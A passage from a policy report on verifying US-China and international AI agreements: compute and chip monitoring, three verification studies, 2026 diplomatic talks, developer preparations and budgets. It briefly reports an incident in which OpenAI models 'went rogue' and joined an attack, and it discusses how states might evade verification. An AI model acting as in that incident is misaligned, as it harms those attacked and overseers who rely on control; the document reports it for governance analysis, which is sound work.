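Even rivals that deeply distrust each other can therefore accept resident foreign inspectors, at least to check something narrow at a fixed point. But inspectors can check only the gate they are watching. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 over a Russian missile that a different organisation had developed, long after the inspectors had left.

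### How AI differs from uranium and missiles

In South Africa and North Korea, physical evidence gave inspectors a second source years after the event. Computation leaves no trace comparable to the americium that exposed North Korea. A chip used to train a forbidden model in March looks much the same in April as one used to serve customers. Much of the corroboration for AI therefore has to come from a commitment that the rival already held when the computation ran.

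Software is also easy to copy. The uranium that inspectors weighed in South Africa couldn't be in two places at once, but a developer can hand over a model, or delete it in front of witnesses, and still have another copy. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. A treaty that tried to control who possesses a model would therefore leave verifiers searching for hidden copies, much as inspectors searched for Iraq's anthrax. Chips are easier to track, like Iraq's imported missiles, because a few suppliers make them and can count them.

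Counting AI chips reveals less than counting SS-20 missiles did, because the same chip can run models for customers in the morning and train a new one in the afternoon. A count shows only what a country could do with its chips, so the verifier also has to learn how it used them.

Compliance is in some ways easier to verify for AI than for weapons programs. A verifier can repeat a segment of a training run if the developer kept the right files, whereas nobody could rerun South Africa's enrichment plant as it was in 1985. A program can also run a test on secret data and report only pass or fail, which avoids the problem that human inspectors, such as those at Votkinsk, remember what an X-ray shows them.

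### Three studies of AI verification

The most detailed studies of what this would take are Baker and colleagues' and Harack and colleagues' reports from 2025, and Scher and Thiergart's from November 2024. Their conclusions differ partly because they imagine different opponents:

| | Who might cheat, and how | What is feasible now | What needs more work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues | A state determined to hide violations that use thousands of chips for months | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and spying, though how well they would work is unclear | Secure chips, network taps and sensors, all of which a cheat could probably get around today |
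| Harack and colleagues | A state that can spread training over many small data centres, makes rapid progress in algorithms, and uses AI for military and intelligence work that the treaty also covers | Pooling resources for a shared project, and sharing knowledge of risks if the sender accepts that others may misuse it | Rules on what data centres compute, which would take a few years of serious effort |
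| Scher and Thiergart | A well-resourced government, although leaders strongly support the agreement | Inspectors who visit data centres, count chips and install cameras | Most other methods, which need years of research |

Baker and colleagues interviewed 18 experts and describe six layers of verification:

1. security features built into AI chips
2. devices that intercept the data passing between chips
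3. sensors that measure power use and similar signals
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence

If fully built, each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself. A rival that distrusted the chips could rely on the sensors, and anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat every layer at once. Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but many of the devices don't exist yet or have never faced a serious attack.

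Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, so that a scheme that works under them should also work in easier conditions. Their preferred scheme combines simple devices in each data centre, used only for verification, with a jointly checked data centre where the two sides' tests can run on secret data. They rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Their rating for a system to detect and respond to AI emergencies rises from "no" to "maybe", and their rating for rules on AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited".

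The clearest disagreement is over which agreements could be verified soon. Scher and Thiergart believe that states could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Harack and colleagues do not think any rule about data-centre computing can be verified yet. Different assumptions explain part of this disagreement. Scher and Thiergart assume that leaders want an agreement enough to let inspectors in, while Harack and colleagues assume that leaders run secret military work on the same machines and will keep inspectors out. Scher and Thiergart might be right if a crisis frightened both governments, but a developer preparing in ordinary times should plan for the conditions that Harack and colleagues assume.

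Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Wasil and colleagues point out that a violator can respond by keeping the team small. That would be difficult for a project that uses thousands of chips, but AI agents now do much of the work that used to need engineers, so a secret project may have fewer people who could report it.

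The studies also differ in the size of violation they try to catch. Baker and colleagues leave out anything much smaller than thousands of chips running for months. Harack and colleagues want to cover small data centres. Scher and Thiergart worry that several groups of about 5,000 chips could train a large model together, and would track chips from the factory instead of searching for hidden buildings. The case for watching smaller groups of chips has become stronger since Anthropic disclosed how little compute most of its 2026 models needed.

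The studies are not independent. Scher also co-wrote Harack and colleagues' report, and Miles Brundage worked on both of the 2025 reports. The studies agree, for instance, that chips are the best thing to monitor and that a serious effort would take years, but such agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart of MIRI estimated that engineers could probably design and test one kind of monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years, assuming somebody did the work. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot that puts network taps and repeat computation on a single rack of Nvidia chips. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's study, published in March 2026, is no more optimistic. It warns that a determined state might manage to train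 models in secret even on the chips that companies now sell specifically for running them.

### US-China contacts

The United States and China have started to discuss AI safety, but nothing they have announced would let either check what the other's developers are doing. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks.

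At a summit in Washington later that week, the governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. Their accounts already differed on the small point of what to call the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese statement announcing an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents".

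ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expected the November talks to cover ways of testing advanced models before their release. Shared tests would help with verification, because two governments can't check a claim about a dangerous capability until they agree on how to measure it. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

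When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent announced the next day that the two sides had agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement also falls in the area that Harack and colleagues consider hardest to verify, so for now each side has to take the other's word.

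AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Export controls could give both sides a reason to want verification. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how a buyer used exported chips, it might not need to ban sales to whole countries. China would get chips and American companies would get customers, though China would have to accept the checks.

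Researchers have gone further than the governments. On 24 November, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which examines how to turn broad goals into claims that can be checked, and how the two countries could develop the tools together so that both trust them. They caution that the methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

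### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both the United States and China, in 2027. It wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, asks countries to agree on four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
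- Governments and the public learn about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third guardrail comes closest to verification, but the announcement doesn't specify who would appoint the experts, what they could see, or whether one country's experts could visit another's developers. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in mid-December. Britain also plans to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

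The compact is still a proposal, and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that the United States may resist anything binding. Even a voluntary text could help developers if it defined what counts as an incident or specified what an independent expert should be able to examine. Companies in different countries could then keep comparable records before any treaty required them to.

### What a developer could prepare alone

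A developer can't negotiate a treaty, but it can give its government evidence to show a rival. The simplest step is to choose witnesses in several countries for its tamper-evident log. The invented developer could send its hourly root to a university in Switzerland and another in China, once its lawyers had confirmed that this was legal. If a treaty came into force in 2029, Chinese inspectors could compare the developer's records with a root that a Chinese institution had held since 2027, and they would know that no American agency had changed the records since. They would still need other checks to detect entries that were false when logged or were never logged.

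Iraq's experience suggests that the developer should also have a witness whenever it disposes of something a verifier may later want to count. If it scraps 4,000 chips, for example, an outsider could record the serial numbers, watch a contractor destroy the chips and sign a dated statement. An outsider should also witness the deletion of a model, although the statement would cover only the copies the outsider saw deleted.

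Buildings are hard to change later, so their layout matters. Harack and colleagues advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. If the invented developer ran military work in the same hall as ordinary research, its government would probably never admit foreign inspectors. If the military work were in a separate building, a treaty could open the rest to inspection, though the rival would want some assurance about the closed building.

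The developer could also build some of its halls so that their chips can't take part in a large training run. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to each other but a very slow link to the outside. If the outside link carried one megabyte a second, it could carry about 250,000 tokens of text a second, at about four bytes a token, which should be plenty for answering customers. To train a model with a trillion weights across many such groups, each group would have to exchange about 2 terabytes after every step, and each exchange would take 23 days. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code or weights.

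This limit could weaken as methods improve. If engineers learned to compress the exchange a thousandfold, it would take about half an hour, and they could also let each group train for longer between exchanges. Services that handle video would need a faster link. The developer should therefore use a link that it can slow down further, and should record every change to the link's speed.

Verification equipment should be tested where its failures do no harm before governments depend on it. Amodo describes a start-up, Lucid Computing, that runs racks of Nvidia chips as a test site. A government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment there and publishes the results, including the failures. A frontier developer could lend such a project a few racks and some realistic workloads. Baker and colleagues recommend pilots like this, including voluntary ones with companies.

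A joint pilot would be more useful to a rival than a national one. In the Joint Verification Experiment of August and September 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured the size of nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. A 1974 treaty limiting the size of tests, which the two countries had signed but not ratified, came into force in December 1990 with new verification rules. If both governments allowed it, an American developer and a Chinese one could test the same network tap on a model whose weights are already public. Neither would have to reveal a valuable secret, and each could look for flaws in equipment that the other might later ask it to trust.

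A developer can also prepare for a treaty in its staff contracts and leases. These could allow international inspectors to interview employees and enter buildings if the government ever agrees to it, so the developer wouldn't have to renegotiate with thousands of employees and dozens of landlords. Only the government can promise employees that it won't punish them for speaking to foreign inspectors, and a rival state would have good reason to ask for that promise in writing.

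## What the measures cost and which to build first

A developer can do much of this before any law or treaty requires it, but somebody has to approve the spending. There are four kinds of cost:

- money and staff
- compute or speed that the checks take from other work
- secrets that outsiders might learn
- legal trouble that the developer's own records might cause

Money and compute are fairly easy to price. Secrets and lawsuits aren't, and for a large developer they are probably the bigger worry.

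### A budget for 100,000 chips

The invented developer's chips supply 876 million chip-hours a year. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $1.75 billion. Published figures fall on both sides of this estimate. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* puts a large cloud company's cost of ownership in July 2026 at $1.86 an hour for Nvidia's GB200 chip and $2.31 for the GB300. Renting costs more. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 for an H100, above the $2.74 paid in actual transactions. Epoch AI's model of a large data centre gives a lower figure of $8.5 million a year per megawatt, which would be about $1.2 billion for the developer's 140 megawatts.

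No published estimate covers the whole set of measures, so this budget rests on assumptions:

- Fifteen people build and run the job database, the chip inventory and the log, at $600,000 each including overheads.
- Evaluators get $10 million a year, the rate in the three-year contract suggested earlier, and also audit the compute reports.
- Training takes up the whole 20% allowance for capabilities research, or 175 million chip-hours.
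- Each chip costs $40,000 with its share of the servers and lasts five years, so the hardware is worth $4 billion.

| Yearly cost | First year | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Logging engineers | $9 million | $9 million |
| Evaluator teams | $10 million | $10 million |
| Repeating part of the training | $0.35 million (0.1%) | $3.5 million (1%) |
| Retrofitted monitoring devices | $1 million (one demonstration) | $8 million to $80 million |
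| Archive, timestamps and board observer | $1 million | $1 million |
| **Total** | **$21 million** | **$32 million to $104 million** |
| **Share of the chips' yearly cost** | **1.2%** | **1.8% to 5.9%** |

The cost estimate for the devices is the least certain. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a modest sum for parts. Five engineers for four months would cost $1 million. The range for the full system comes from Cankaya's untested targets of 1% and 10% of the price of the monitored hardware.

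Evaluators need a lot of money for AI use as well as salaries. Three people produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that they used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI credits. If $7.2 million of the $10 million paid for 12 people at the engineers' rate, the remaining $2.8 million would cover the AI use for seven investigations of that size.

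Repeating 0.1% of a year's training is cheap but unlikely to catch a developer that faked 1% of it. If the training has 10,000 segments, the verifier repeats ten and has a 10% chance of catching the developer. Repeating 1% raises the chance to 63%, and repeating 3%, which costs about $10.5 million, raises it to 95%. Repeating 0.1% would also give a 95% chance, for $350,000, if the developer divided the training into 300,000 segments, but it would then have to save and hash a checkpoint about every 105 seconds.

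The budget leaves out protected computing, which might cost more than all the staff. If the losses match those Asad and Grunseid measured on Nvidia's newer chips, protecting the whole fleet would cut its output by roughly 3% to 5%, worth $49 million to $88 million a year. The developer would do better to turn protection on only where a rule requires it, such as on the machines that run a new model during its 14-day wait.

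Doubling both staff lines would raise the first-year share from 1.2% to 2.3%. A large developer could still afford that, but a small one might not be able to. A company with 5,000 chips that needed the same staff would spend almost a quarter as much on verification as on its chips. Legislators should consider this when a big developer offers to help write the rules, because an expensive standard may give it an advantage over smaller competitors.

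None of these figures includes the cost of obeying the rules. Giving up most capabilities research would matter far more to the developer than paying 15 engineers to prove it had done so.

### Secrets and lawsuits

Some measures put the developer's secrets at much greater risk than others. A published root reveals almost nothing. If the developer published its compute shares every two weeks, a rival could work out when it was about to start a large training run. An evaluator who has read the training code knows much more, and may later work somewhere else.

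Confidential reporting would lower the risk. Krawec (2026) suggests in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that developers could submit hardware inventories privately to a central body, as countries do with their nuclear declarations. But no such body exists for AI.

Better records can also make an honest developer easier to sue. Dean and Larsen want compute reports to carry legal liability, and shareholders might then sue a company that misjudged a few doubtful computing jobs. They might also sue over a written warning that managers considered and overrode for good reasons. A developer without such records avoids these claims, at least until a regulator asks for the records.

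### Who pays and who gains

OpenAI provided the credits for the Hugging Face investigation free of charge. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, points out that the investigators used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The researchers themselves warned that this dependence could weaken the investigation, according to Perrigo. The developer under investigation had in effect supplied both the money and the main tool. (The European Union is building up expertise of its own, and appointed 60 independent experts in June.)

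The developer itself benefits from this spending. Records of who ran which model help it catch thieves and disgruntled employees as well as satisfy auditors. *AViD Workshop 2026* cites protection against insiders and tampering as a commercial reason to build verifiable inference. Customers may also pay more for proof that they are getting the model they ordered, though it isn't clear how much more.

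Other benefits go mostly to everyone except the developer that builds the tools. Harack and colleagues argue that research and policy work done now can lower the cost of later agreements and ease states' security concerns. David (in Somerville) thinks a treaty is more likely if the tools are closer to ready. A developer that wants a treaty would value this, but so would rivals that paid nothing towards the tools.

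Early builders also gain influence over standards, which can be good or bad for the public. A developer with a working system will have an advantage when officials ask what is practical. When Casper and colleagues wrote their principles for counting compute in 2025, the only other open guidelines they knew of came from the Frontier Model Forum, a group of large technology companies. Singer and colleagues expect how California carries out its frontier AI law to affect governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

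### Would competitors free-ride?

A competitor could let the first developer pay for the design, make the mistakes and take the criticism, then copy whatever worked. Saving money is a weak reason to wait, because the two chips that SemiAnalysis priced differ in hourly cost by 24%, about 20 times the first-year share in the budget. Avoiding scrutiny is a better reason. METR could criticise the wording of Anthropic's public risk report only because Anthropic had let it read the private version, and a company that shares no private documents avoids that kind of criticism.

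A rival can avoid most of the development cost of a network tap or a job database by copying the design or code. But if it starts keeping logs in 2029, it will have no logs from 2027, however good the software is by then. Free-riding is therefore a serious problem for research on new devices, which governments or a shared fund should probably pay for. It is a much smaller problem for record-keeping, though a gap in the logs hurts the rival only if somebody eventually asks to see them.

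Dean and Larsen argue that if a company can prove it is slowing down, rivals and the public can trust it. They hope that, instead of free-riding, this could start a "race to the top" as evidence of risk grows. OpenAI gave this a little support when it announced embedded assessments about two months after Amodei proposed them. But OpenAI's terms were narrower, and the White House was pressing for outside auditors at the same time, so competition may not have been the cause.

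Common rules would change the incentive more reliably. Once Illinois's annual audits begin, for example, no large frontier developer will be able to save money by skipping them. California passed two related laws in September. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But state laws can't bind a developer that operates only in China, so the incentive problem remains unsolved internationally.

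Another approach is to give legal credit for good records. American sentencing guidelines already give similar credit to companies that had an effective compliance programme when they committed a federal crime. A company starts with five culpability points, and the programme removes three, which cuts the range of possible fines by 60%. The company loses this credit if it unreasonably delays reporting the offence.

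The same discount would do little under current AI laws. New York's largest fine is $3 million, so 60% off would save a developer $1.8 million, compared with a first-year cost of $21 million. The credit would have to apply to something worth more, such as damages in a large lawsuit or permission to start the next training run.

### Weak standards and false assurance

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's laws, arguing that the state would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua. The association has an interest in lighter regulation, but the risk is real, because once auditors have trained staff and sold contracts around one checklist, they have a reason to defend it.

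False assurance may be worse than no assurance. In 2012 the inspection company TÜV Rheinland audited working conditions at a clothing factory in the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh. The building collapsed the following April, killing more than 1,100 people, and the company said its audit hadn't covered the structure. An auditor could similarly confirm that every job an AI developer logged stayed within the 20% limit without looking for unlogged ones. The public might reasonably take this as proof that the developer had kept its promise.

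The usual reply is that pilots expose faults before much depends on them. In August 2026, for example, researchers tested a way for an evaluator to keep its questions secret from a developer while the developer kept its weights secret from the evaluator. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap Google model, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If its weights had leaked, Google would have lost much less than if its best model's weights had.

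This reply is right about equipment, where someone can attack the pilot and publish what broke. It is less convincing about standards, because a weak standard can pass its pilot by requiring little. To guard against this, each early standard should expire after, say, two years unless a regulator renews it. The developer should also separate evidence collection from evaluation, as *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* recommends. Verifiers could then replace a poor definition of capabilities research and still use the old records.

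California has until January 2028 to certify verification organisations. From January 2029, only registered auditors may do the audits that AB 1405 covers. In the meantime, regulators could have two auditors examine the same developer and see whether they agree.

### The order of building

A developer should start by recording as much as it lawfully can, because it can't recreate a record it never made. If a private record turns out to be useless, the developer can delete it later, provided that no investigation is likely. It should take longer to decide what to disclose, since it can't take back a secret it has published.

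| When | What to build | How easily the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| This month | Stop deleting job, access and model-use logs. Save the code, seeds and data order of each run. Get an hourly root timestamped by two outside services. Start the chip inventory and the board's decision records. | Easily, while the records stay private |
| Within a year | Link related jobs in one database. Have two teams classify the same two weeks of work. Sign an evaluator contract, repeat some training segments and test network taps on a few racks. | At a price, and evaluators can't forget what they have learned |
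| When the hardware is ready | Fit taps and filters across the fleet. Buy chips with guarantee processors. | With difficulty, since it means rewiring halls or replacing chips |
| When governments agree | Submit inventories to an international body. Admit foreign inspectors. Build a jointly overseen data centre. | Only by breaking or renegotiating the agreement |

Krawec's ratings of 24 nuclear inspection tools support the same conclusion. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating because companies already do some of it, while compulsory hardware inventories get a low one because they need a body with the power to demand them. That is a reason to delay submitting an inventory, but a developer can compile its own now. Of three tools discussed in detail, Krawec rates a public database of news reports, patents and chip shipments as the most feasible because it doesn't require any company's consent.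 Analysts who maintain the IAEA's equivalent spend five minutes to an hour a day on it.

Fleet-wide monitoring may be possible sooner if it doesn't require new equipment. The AViD summary describes a proposal by Mauricio Baker of RAND to test what a machine's memory contains, or have the machine prove that it has erased its memory. This would save money and avoid putting outsiders' devices in the data centre.

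Some delays only postpone a check. A better classifier, a faster proof system or a secure room for repeating computations can all work on old records when they become available. Other delays destroy evidence permanently, because the developer has to capture it by a certain point:

- seeds and data order, before the first training step
- checkpoints, before the software overwrites them
- the model behind each internal request, during the 14-day wait
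- proof of a file's date, when somebody creates the file
- serial numbers of scrapped chips, before the recycler shreds them
- network traffic, as it crosses the cable (until the taps are in place, the developer's own timestamped records are the best substitute)

The seeds have the nearest deadline. Anthropic plans to start pretraining its next model in January 2027, and any developer starting a run that month has only a few weeks to decide what to save.
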